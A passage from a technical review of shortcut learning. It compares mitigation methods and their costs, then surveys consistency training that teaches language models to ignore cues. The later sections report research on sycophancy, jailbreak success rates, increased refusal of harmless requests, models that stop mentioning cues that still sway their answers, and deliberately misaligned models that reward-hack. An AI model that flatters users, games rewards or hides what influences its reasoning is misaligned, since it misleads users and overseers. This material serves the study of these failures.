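| Group DRO, object labels only | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
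| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Labelling one shortcut made the network perform worse when the other was misleading, just as in the three-feature example. Labelling one shortcut still improved performance in the worst case, where both were misleading. Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the unlabelled shortcut, but the three-feature example shows that accuracy can fall without amplification. Alavi worked out the conditions for a linear classifier that sums weighted votes from its features. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p in training, its vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)). The classifier is right when the votes for the correct class have more total weight than the votes against it.

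In one of Alavi's simulations, the core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and had a weight of 1.39. Three shortcuts agreed 95%, 88% and 60% of the time and had weights of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Suppose only the second shortcut points to the wrong class. The weights then favor the correct class by about 2.7, but if the engineer removes the first shortcut, they favor the wrong class by 0.2.

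In the worst case, all three shortcuts point to the wrong class and the correct class loses by 4.0. Removing the first shortcut reduces the deficit to 1.0. If the second is removed as well, the correct class wins by 1.0, even though the classifier still uses the third. An engineer therefore only has to remove enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the rest.

Alavi proved that in this model, removing a shortcut cannot lower worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on a group where that shortcut was helping. The proof assumes that the shortcuts are independent given the label and that training edits every input correctly. The results on the bird photographs were consistent with this. Varying the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Varying both shortcuts raised worst-group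 accuracy to 98.2%.

Reducing reliance on one shortcut can also actually increase reliance on another. Li and colleagues tested CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another, on UrbanCars. It made networks less sensitive to the object, but accuracy when both shortcuts were misleading fell from 28.4% to 10.1%. This accuracy should have risen if the only change had been less reliance on the object, so the networks must have come to rely more on the background relative to the car.

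Inferring the missing labels can reduce a network's reliance on one irrelevant feature while increasing its reliance on another. EIIL uses the errors of a partly trained network to sort the training examples into environments for methods such as invariant risk minimization. After one pass through the UrbanCars dataset, the network relied mainly on the background. Using environments inferred at that point reduced the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but increased the drop caused by a misleading object from 11.2 to 24.7. After a second pass, the network relied more on the object, and the environments inferred then had the opposite effect.

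Some shortcuts go unnoticed for years. Researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li and colleagues reported that many of its training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding one to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

They also report that augmentations aimed at texture or background strengthen this shortcut, but the evidence is weak. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after either augmentation. The test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

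Their own remedy trains a separate final layer for each augmentation, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, it classified more than 90% of images correctly even when both shortcuts were misleading. The method helps when instructions conflict, but not when one is missing, because a designer still has to name every type of shortcut.

Learning to ignore some shortcuts also doesn't teach a network to ignore others. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders, to pictures of cats and dogs and trained a network to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on average on pictures where only the other four shortcuts were misleading, and none of the 15 groups of such pictures improved. A language model trained to ignore some irrelevant cues could similarly fail to ignore cues held out of its training.

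### Can software find the missing shortcuts?

A learner cannot tell from labels alone which of two predictive features is the shortcut. Alavi proves this by considering the inputs on which the two features disagree. On those inputs, any classifier's accuracy if the first feature is the core one and its accuracy if the second is the core one add up to 100%.

Any search therefore needs outside knowledge. Alavi's method compares a network's mistakes with its most confident correct answers and uses a language model to suggest what differs in the context. It then edits the suspected shortcut and measures how much the network's score changes. On UrbanCars, the method identified both shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% when the method could choose from exact edits prepared in advance, but only to 72.0% when an image generator made them. Across three datasets, including UrbanCars,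 only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checks changed the type of background. On photographs of celebrities, the generated edits brought no improvement.

Shortcuts can also mask each other's effects. When the pictures of cats and dogs had eight shortcuts, altering one rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still supported it. A search for changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search for changes in the score found all eight. The chest X-rays may pose the same problem. Most regions of an NIH scan reveal the hospital, so painting over the token might not change any diagnosis, even if the network relies heavily on the hospital.

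Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that penalising some shortcuts can increase reliance on others, but regard this mainly as a problem of finding the shortcuts and drawing the masks. Doing both would fully solve the problem only if each shortcut could be marked separately. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, notes that a single token may carry information from more than one shortcut, and leaves the effects of interactions between shortcuts as an open question.

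### How the five methods compare

The table collects the evidence on each gap, including earlier results on edits, environments and symmetries. "Untested" means that none of these studies tests the gap directly. Several gaps are untested, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests this is partly because researchers often develop methods in isolation and rarely compare them with similar approaches.

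| Method | Classes never transformed | Examples without an instruction | Inaccurate instructions | Unnamed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Invariance transfers poorly unless classes are distinct or transformations dense | The shortcut keeps some weight (linear models only) | A few label-changing edits can do serious harm, especially if some shortcuts remain | They stay in use; the worst case usually improves, but some groups get worse |
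| Counterfactual data | Untested | The shortcut keeps some weight (two-number example only) | Mixed results when edits have wrong labels | Complete edits remove any shortcut they leave unchanged; incomplete edits can strengthen shortcuts |
| Invariant risk minimization | Untested | Untested | Untested | Shortcuts survive if there are too few environments; inferred environments suppress one and expose another |
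| Architectural constraints | The invariance covers every class | No gap, since the constraint covers every input | A wrong symmetry can be worse than none | Building in one symmetry does not guarantee another |
| Explanation penalties | Untested | Cert-R4 works until no masks remain; unclear for older methods | Enlarged masks do most harm, shrunken ones little | Untested in deep networks; some groups get worse in the three-feature example |

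## What each method costs in computation, labelling and tuning

The five methods differ as much in what they require as in how reliable they are. Some slow down training, some need a person to work on every example, and some need many trial runs to find a good setting.

### Counting passes through the network

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each weight. According to *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a full step takes about as much as three forward passes. The backward pass takes more because each layer requires two calculations, one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer and one for the gradient with respect to the layer's own weights.

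Augmentation adds almost no computation if the network sees one randomly altered copy of each image at a time. Training on K copies together takes as much computation as K ordinary steps. The five rotated copies that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added for each molecule multiplied the computation by six without improving the scaling exponent, so their curve implies a loss nearly 30% higher than without the copies for the same computation. Adding a term that rewards agreement between copies takes little extra computation, because it reuses their outputs.

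With counterfactual data, each training step takes the same amount of computation as before, but adding one edited copy of each example doubles the number of steps in a pass through the data.

A training step of IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM), also takes about as much computation as an ordinary step. The penalty needs one derivative per environment, taken only with respect to w, the number that multiplies the network's output. For squared error, this derivative is the average of 2·f(x)·(f(x) − y) over the environment's examples, and the forward pass has already computed every f(x). A single backward pass then covers all the losses and penalties.

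An explanation penalty takes more computation because the loss itself contains a gradient. After the forward pass, the software computes the gradient with respect to the input, which takes about as much arithmetic as another forward pass because it skips the weight gradients. It then differentiates both calculations with respect to the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the two combined. The total is about 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 forward passes, or two ordinary training steps.

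Adversarial perturbation with k inner steps repeats the first two calculations k times, then trains on both the original and the perturbed example. This takes as much computation as (2k + 6)/3 ordinary steps, or 6.7 when k is 7. For interval bounds, Ghitu and colleagues say the interval calculations take at most four times the computation of a standard forward and backward pass. Training must also differentiate the bounds, which takes further computation.

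Heo and colleagues timed several of these methods on skin-lesion images. The table gives multiples of ordinary training.

| Method | Rough count | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 2 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial perturbation, seven steps | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds | About 5 or less | 2.2 |
| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | About 6 or less | 3.5 |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial perturbation | 7.7 | 7.0 |

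The pass counts roughly match the measured run times, though adversarial perturbation was faster than its count would imply, perhaps because some work, such as loading images, doesn't grow with the number of passes. In Heo and colleagues' measurements, interval bounds cut run time by a factor of about two compared with adversarial perturbation, although they write that the reduction is tenfold.

Interval bounds take little computation, but they loosen as networks grow. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues report interval results for ResNet-18, the largest image network they tested. Cert-R4, the interval version of Ghitu and colleagues' method, lost accuracy quickly when they changed the number of layers, so it may need to be tuned again for each new architecture.

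### Arithmetic and elapsed time

Averaging over transformed copies of the input multiplies the computation needed for both training and every prediction. Augmentation, counterfactual data, IRM and explanation penalties leave the finished network as fast as before.

The cost of equivariant layers is harder to state, because training time depends on how well the arithmetic suits the hardware:

time = operations / (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

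Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large blocks of numbers. Equivariant layers often split the work into many small pieces, such as rotating the features for each pair of neighbouring atoms into its own frame of reference. Suppose an ordinary network needs 100 units of arithmetic and reaches 50% of peak speed, while an equivariant one needs 60 units and reaches 20%. The equivariant network does less arithmetic but takes 300 units of time, compared with 200 for the ordinary one.

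In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, the networks happened to rank in the same order by operations as by time, but the number of weights would have predicted neither well. Their plain network did about two operations per weight for each atom in a forward pass, and the equivariant networks did more.

### The price of an edit

An engineer writes a transformation for augmentation or builds a symmetry into the architecture once, regardless of the dataset's size. The environment labels used in invariant risk minimization are often free, but paying for more labels can't add a new environment, such as another hospital, to the data.

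Counterfactual edits require work on every example. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each verification. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four to revise a sentence for natural language inference. The study cost $10,778 and produced about 11,500 usable edited examples, or $0.94 each, not counting the researchers' own time.

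Khashabi and colleagues paid only $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a typical new question costs $0.60. If r is the ratio of these prices, a group of one new question and c − 1 edited versions costs

1 + (c − 1)·r

times as much as a single new question. With r = 1/3, a group of four costs twice as much as one question. A budget of $900 therefore buys either 1,500 new questions or 750 groups containing 3,000 questions. They estimated that the edited set would do about 10% better on questions edited by experts and 5% better on questions from another dataset. Editing was worthwhile when r was 0.6 or less.

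But r may be close to 1. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked professional annotators to produce sentence pairs for natural language inference. The annotators took three to four minutes per prompt, usually for three pairs, whether they filled empty boxes or edited supplied text. They probably spent most of that time reading and thinking, which editing also requires. They could delete the supplied text, so the study didn't quite test minimal edits. Still, as Joshi and He point out, the result undermines the argument that edits are cheap.

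Bowman and colleagues improved their data in one respect by giving annotators a copy of the premise to edit, which largely removed the usual link between negation and contradiction. However, none of their new procedures produced data that helped models more on other language tasks.

### Masks without drawing

Outlining an irrelevant region takes less thought than rewriting an example, but each image still needs its own outline unless software can help. Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet, from 2021, replaced most of the drawing with judgements about neurons in a trained network. Maps show where in an image a neuron responds. People looked at examples and judged whether the neuron was responding to the object or to something irrelevant, and the maps then served as masks for many more images. The version that Heo and colleagues describe has 52,521 images in 232 classes, or about 226 per class.

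This process can only find shortcuts that the original network had already learned, and the masks are only as precise as the maps.

Heo and colleagues tried the masks on six classes with about 600 images. They measured relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise on the irrelevant region lowers accuracy less than noise on the core region does. Ordinary training scored 47.9, with 96.4% accuracy. The gradient penalty raised the score to 52.5 but lowered accuracy to 88.3%, while combining it with adversarial perturbation gave a score of 65.0 and 94.6% accuracy. In a separate test by Ghitu and colleagues, the adversarial version of R4 raised the score from 48.5 to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy. Both studies used the same masks for training and scoring, so we can't tell from these results whether the masks cover the right regions.

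Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough, which would cut the cost of drawing masks by four-fifths.

### Tuning on data where the shortcut works

In the two-number example, raising the strength of the gradient penalty from 0 to 10 lowers accuracy on familiar data from 92% to 86%, but raises accuracy when s reverses from 50% to 82%. An engineer who tunes the strength for accuracy on familiar data will therefore set it to 0.

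Choosing a useful strength requires labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. With 100 such examples, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about four points. That is precise enough to prefer strength 10 to strength 1, which scores 67%, but not to distinguish strength 10 from removing s completely, which scores 84%. For IRM, an engineer can tune on scans from a held-out hospital, but this leaves one fewer environment for training, and there may already be too few.

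Heo and colleagues had unusually helpful data for tuning. In their Decoy-MNIST validation images, the decoy matched a randomly chosen wrong digit, so a network that relied on it scored badly. Someone with only the original training images and masks could not have tuned the methods this way.

Tuning can also make a method that uses less computation per run use more in total. For the gradient penalty, Heo and colleagues considered four penalty strengths and four levels of weight decay. Trying every combination takes 16 runs, each using 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary run, which is equivalent to about 37 ordinary runs. Testing adversarial perturbation at five sizes takes five runs at 4.9 times the computation, equivalent to about 25. Engineers can't safely skip the search over weight decay, since the gradient penalty's success depends heavily on the level chosen.

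Replacing s with a random draw and building an exact symmetry into the architecture both avoid the need to tune a strength setting. To check that either method has worked, an engineer still needs examples where the shortcut fails.

### Simpler uses of the same labels

Anyone with examples where the shortcut fails can also train on them. *Group balancing* gives every combination of label and shortcut equal weight, either by discarding examples from the larger groups or by drawing more often from the smaller ones. Discarding reduces computation but can remove most of the data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 training pictures, so cutting every group to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. Drawing equally from the groups keeps all the pictures but shows each of those 56 about 21 times in a pass of the usual length, so the network can easily memorise them.

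This baseline is hard to beat. Discarding examples did better than IRM and every other method in Tan and colleagues' comparison, and much of eX2L's success depended on balanced sampling.

Balancing needs examples of every combination, though. In the skin-lesion data, none of the cancers has a coloured patch, so a patch predicts "not cancer" however an engineer weights the groups. In Heo and colleagues' tests on this data, group DRO reached 58.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training. The gradient penalty with adversarial perturbation reached 67.5%, which made the masks worth the labelling effort in this case.

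*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues studied in 2022, needs even less computation. An engineer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except its final layer, and refits that layer on a small balanced dataset. The idea is that the network has usually already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

In the two-number example, refitting the last layer works if the frozen network supplies r and s separately. If the engineer refits it on 400 examples, with s reversed in half of them, the expected weights are 1/2 on r and 0 on s. The standard error of the weight on s is 0.025, so accuracy is about 84% whether or not s reverses. If the frozen network supplies only the sum r + s, refitting can't separate them, and accuracy stays at 50% when s reverses.

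### A budget for 10,000 images

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 chest X-rays and wants a network to ignore one known shortcut, the metal token. The following prices are assumptions, except for the cost of an edit and the training multiples:

- One ordinary training run costs $10.
- A programmer earns $60 an hour and needs eight hours to write software that finds and replaces or removes the token, or one hour to attach hospital names to the scans.
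- An annotator earns $15 an hour, and takes 30 seconds to outline a token or three seconds to record its design.
- An edit costs $0.94, as in Kaushik and colleagues' study. This is surely too low for X-rays, since convincingly adding or removing signs of pneumonia takes medical skill.
- The token gives the wrong clue in 5% of scans.

| Method | Human labour | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation, replacing the token | $480 | 1 run, $10 | $490 |
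| Counterfactual data, one edit per scan | $9,400 | 1 run on twice the data, $20 | $9,420 |
| IRM, five penalty strengths | $60 | 5 runs, $50 | $110 |
| Architectural constraint, removing the token from the input | $480 | 1 run, $10 | $490 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 settings | $1,250 | 37 runs' worth, $368 | $1,618 |
| Adversarial perturbation, five settings | $1,250 | 25 runs' worth, $245 | $1,495 |
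| Group balancing | $125 | 1 run, $10 | $135 |
| Last-layer retraining | $50 | 1 run, $10 | $60 |

Last-layer retraining is the cheapest method because someone has to record the token's design on only 4,000 held-back scans. About 200 of those will have a misleading token, which is enough for a balanced set of 400. Checking or tuning the other methods would need a similar set, adding about $50 to the cost of each.

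Masking a fifth of the scans would reduce the total to $618 for the gradient penalty and $495 for adversarial perturbation. Software that finds the token could also draw the masks, but it could just as easily replace the token, and then there would be no need to search for a penalty strength.

How the methods rank by cost depends on the price of a training run. At $1,000 a run, which is still very little for a large language model, the gradient penalty would cost about $38,000, adversarial perturbation about $26,000 and counterfactual data $11,400. Counterfactual data with complete edits would also stop the other traces of the hospital from predicting the label, which the methods that act only on the token would not do.

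## Consistency training: teaching language models to ignore cues

Language models often change their answers because of something in the prompt that should not matter. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model becomes more likely to choose B, even when B is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. The user's opinion is a *cue*, a part of the prompt that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

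*Consistency training* adapts data augmentation to teach language models to ignore cues. It pairs a *clean prompt*, which contains only a question, with a *cued prompt*, which contains the same question and a cue. The training target for the cued prompt is the model's own answer to the clean prompt. Unlike in image augmentation, the model supplies the label, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

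### Training on the model's own words

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, known as BCT. They first asked a model to reason step by step about a clean question and recorded its response, y. They then added a cue that pointed to a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to produce y anyway. The loss is the usual one for training on text:

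loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | cued prompt), summed over the pairs.

Because the cue pointed to a random option, it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid the suggested answer instead of ignoring the suggestion.

In the two-number example, let s be the cue, with s = 0 when the prompt doesn't contain one. The ordinarily trained model, with weights (1/3, 1/3), outputs r/3 on a clean prompt. Consistency training uses that output as the target for the cued prompt, whatever the value of s, so only the weights (1/3, 0) bring the loss to zero. The resulting model ignores s, and its accuracy is again 84% whether or not s reverses.

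Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 prompts paired with clean responses. The prompts all used one cue, a suggested answer, with slightly different wordings. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities, and trained a control model in the same way but without cues. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the answer changed.

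| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Symbol that marked the right answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging if it was wise | 34% | 33% | 25% |
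| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training reduced the effect of the suggested answer by 86% and the average effect of the other cues by 37%. The control accounts for about a third of the second reduction, so some of it came from fine-tuning on the model's own answers and not from the pairs. Training with a single wording of the cue reduced the effect of held-out cues by only 20%. BCT did not reduce the model's sensitivity to the order of the options, perhaps because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore.

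### Training on internal activations

BCT trains what the model writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed training the calculations that come first. A language model is usually a *transformer*, a stack of layers that keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds to these lists, and the running totals are called the *residual stream*. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

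loss(θ) = average over positions t and layers l of ‖h_θ,t,l(cued prompt) − h₀,t,l(clean prompt)‖².

Here h_θ is the residual stream of the model being trained, and h₀ is the original model's, which stays fixed. The positions are at the end of the prompt, where the clean and cued versions have the same text. Training on all positions made the model's behaviour unstable.

A network could partly satisfy the agreement terms used in vision by reacting less to everything. ACT prevents this because one side of the comparison is frozen.

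Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on a cued prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt, at every layer and every position in the prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the cue must affect the answer through several layers.

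They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three collections and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy, with its accuracy on the unaltered exam in brackets.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 64.0% (58.6%) | 61.7% (61.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 82.4% (77.7%) | 80.0% (78.7%) |
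| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 73.3% (66.5%) | 74.0% (66.0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 79.5% (82.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 86.7% (87.8%) | 89.2% (89.1%) |

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy. General accuracy mostly held steady or rose slightly, but ACT lowered it by more than two points on the smallest model and on Gemini. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT also did far worse than overwriting activations, which reached 86%. ACT may not have matched the clean activations closely, and it covered only part of the prompt.

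BCT was clearly better than ACT at preventing *jailbreaks*, prompts that lead a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average jailbreak success rate over two test sets was 57.5% before training, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% after BCT and to 88.3% after ACT. The test used only 191 harmless requests, all of which look harmful, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Using both methods together gave about the same result as BCT alone.

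### Keeping the targets up to date

Using the model's own answers also avoids teaching it the weaknesses of an older model. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to train Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. In the jailbreak experiments, the older answers came from the previous generation of Google's models, and the disadvantage of using them was less consistent.

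BCT records its targets once, before training starts, and the model changes while it trains on them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write a new response to the cued prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scored each word as if it were answering the clean prompt. Training lowers the average of

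log p_θ(word | cued prompt, earlier words) − log p₀(word | clean prompt, earlier words).

This estimates the KL divergence between the two models' responses. A word that the cue made more likely gets a high value, so training makes the word less likely.

Across three models, the sycophancy rate was 15.4% before training, 11.2% with recorded targets and 8.1% with the new method. Training on recorded targets sometimes damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics score by 28 points. The new method largely avoided such losses.

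### Other places to enforce consistency

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, developed a method for each. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others:

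loss = average over layers, attention heads and positions of JSD(pattern on clean prompt ‖ pattern on cued prompt).

An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel, and JSD is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the numbers inside the feed-forward step:

loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between the clean and cued values.

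Both methods adjust only the attention weights. MLPCT therefore has to change the information that reaches the feed-forward step.

Averaged over five models, AttCT cut the biased reasoning rate on held-out sycophancy tests to about 2% of its original value, and MLPCT cut it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT. However, some Gemma models produce increasingly distressed text when a user rejects every answer over a long conversation. BCT almost eliminated this, but ACT, AttCT and MLPCT made it worse. Those three methods compare activations at positions that the clean and cued prompts share, so they are poorly suited to a problem that appears in the responses.

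Gautam and colleagues also checked whether training against one failure affected others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, where lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to before | Jailbreak success | Frustration score, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| MLPCT against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
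| BCT against frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against frustration made jailbreaks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training a model to ignore one kind of pressure can therefore have unintended effects on its other behaviour.

They count the third row as positive transfer because training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy. But that training did not reduce jailbreaks, so the improvement is hard to credit to a general resistance to misleading prompts. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT on Gemma 3 27B, with requests from the same collection, and cut jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two studies built their training data differently, which may explain why only one reduced jailbreaks.

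### Training on one cue and testing on five others

Cues can take endless forms, so no training set can cover every cue a model should ignore. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how far training on one cue generalises. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on fairly easy questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on very hard questions with that cue and five others.

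BCT greatly reduced the influence of the trained cue on both models. It also reduced the average influence of the five held-out cues on Llama. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, that average did not differ significantly from the original model's, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick with a wrong answer inserted earlier in the conversation. This was the only cue that spanned more than one turn. Chua and colleagues had found a modest improvement on a similar cue, so an improvement on one model may not carry over to another.

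Imran and colleagues proposed an alternative that trains only the final choice. Their method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), samples many responses to each prompt and counts how often the model gives the cued answer. Let p_cued and p_clean be these rates for the two prompts, and let T be 1 if a particular response gives the cued answer and 0 if it does not. The reward for a response to the cued prompt is

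reward = −(p_cued − p_clean) · (T − p_cued).

Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that gives the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely, so the 40% rate falls. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero.

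RMCT reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On held-out cues, it matched BCT on Llama and did better on GPT-OSS-20B, where its average improvement was significant. RMCT needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But for each question, RMCT samples 128 responses to each of the two prompts. That makes 16,384 responses, compared with the 4,096 examples used for BCT, so by this count RMCT takes roughly four times as much computation.

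Some of the measured switches to the cued answer were probably due to chance. Imran and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, and the models answered at most about a quarter of the clean questions correctly, so their answers may have varied a good deal between samples.

The study's other main finding is that models mentioned cues much less often after BCT, even when a cue had changed their answer. When a model mentions a cue in its reasoning, people can sometimes detect that the cue influenced it. The control models, trained without cues, did not show this change. The likely cause is that the model wrote BCT's target responses without seeing a cue, so training on them discourages mentioning the cue as well as using it.

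RMCT doesn't reward or punish the wording of a response, and it mostly preserved mentions of the cue. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which mentioned the trained cue less often. A model that mentions a cue less after consistency training may therefore still be using it, so engineers have to compare its answers with and without the cue.

### Ignoring correct cues as well

A user's suggestion is sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions. They then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. All four methods made them follow both kinds much less often,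 and by similar amounts.

The two-number example predicts this, since a model that puts no weight on s cannot benefit when s is right. The training data also did little to encourage use of the cue, which named the correct answer for only 20% of the questions. Most questions had four options, so the cue was no better than a guess. A model could still benefit from a correct suggestion if it recognised the answer when it saw it, but none of the four methods rewards that.

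Gupta and colleagues tried using training targets for BCT that depended on whether the cue was right. The resulting models kept more of their response to correct cues but resisted fewer wrong ones. A more promising approach, which they cite from other work, uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with cues that are right half the time. But it requires answer labels, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

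The position of the cue also mattered. During training, the cue always came before the question. When it came there in testing too, every method removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. When the same cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. Results for BCT and RMCT varied more, and RMCT on Llama depended least on position.

Placing the training cues at four different positions made BCT work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning. Augmentation had the same weakness on images, where networks that had seen a digit in seven orientations often failed on the eighth.

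The researchers also examined a small group of attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. In the trained models, resetting these heads to the values they would have had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Training had therefore weakened the cue's effect, but the cue still influenced answers through these heads.

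This finding complicates earlier evidence that BCT works differently from methods that train internal activations. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved clean and cued activations further apart, while ACT hardly improved BCT's loss. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT changed the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT changed it in a different direction. These results can all be true if the methods make different changes that reduce the influence of the same heads.

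Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without any cues, can provide part of the benefit, but not reliably. It reduced how often Gemma followed the trained cue by two-thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama follow cues more. The experiments cover two small models that answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering.

### When the clean answer is already faulty

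Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. That assumption fails in the three-feature example if the second shortcut, t, is present in both the clean and cued prompts. The original model's clean output is then r/4 + t/4, and consistency training teaches it to give that output with or without the cue. The model keeps using t and does worse than before if only t reverses, as when an engineer suppresses only s.

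Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this concern on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- *Emergent misalignment*, or broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.
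- Reliance on a shortcut, such as a link between the rating of a restaurant and whether the review mentions its ambience.
- Sycophancy, in the form of confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT. The table shows the average change in the models' rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, and the share of 20 runs in which that rate fell.

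| Fault | ACT: change | ACT: runs improved | BCT: change | BCT: runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Shortcut reliance | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

BCT and ACT both greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but on average they increased sycophancy. The increase is well established for ACT, but for BCT the split between better and worse runs could be due to chance. The other five methods, which generate new training examples from the model's own responses, also made sycophancy worse more often than better.

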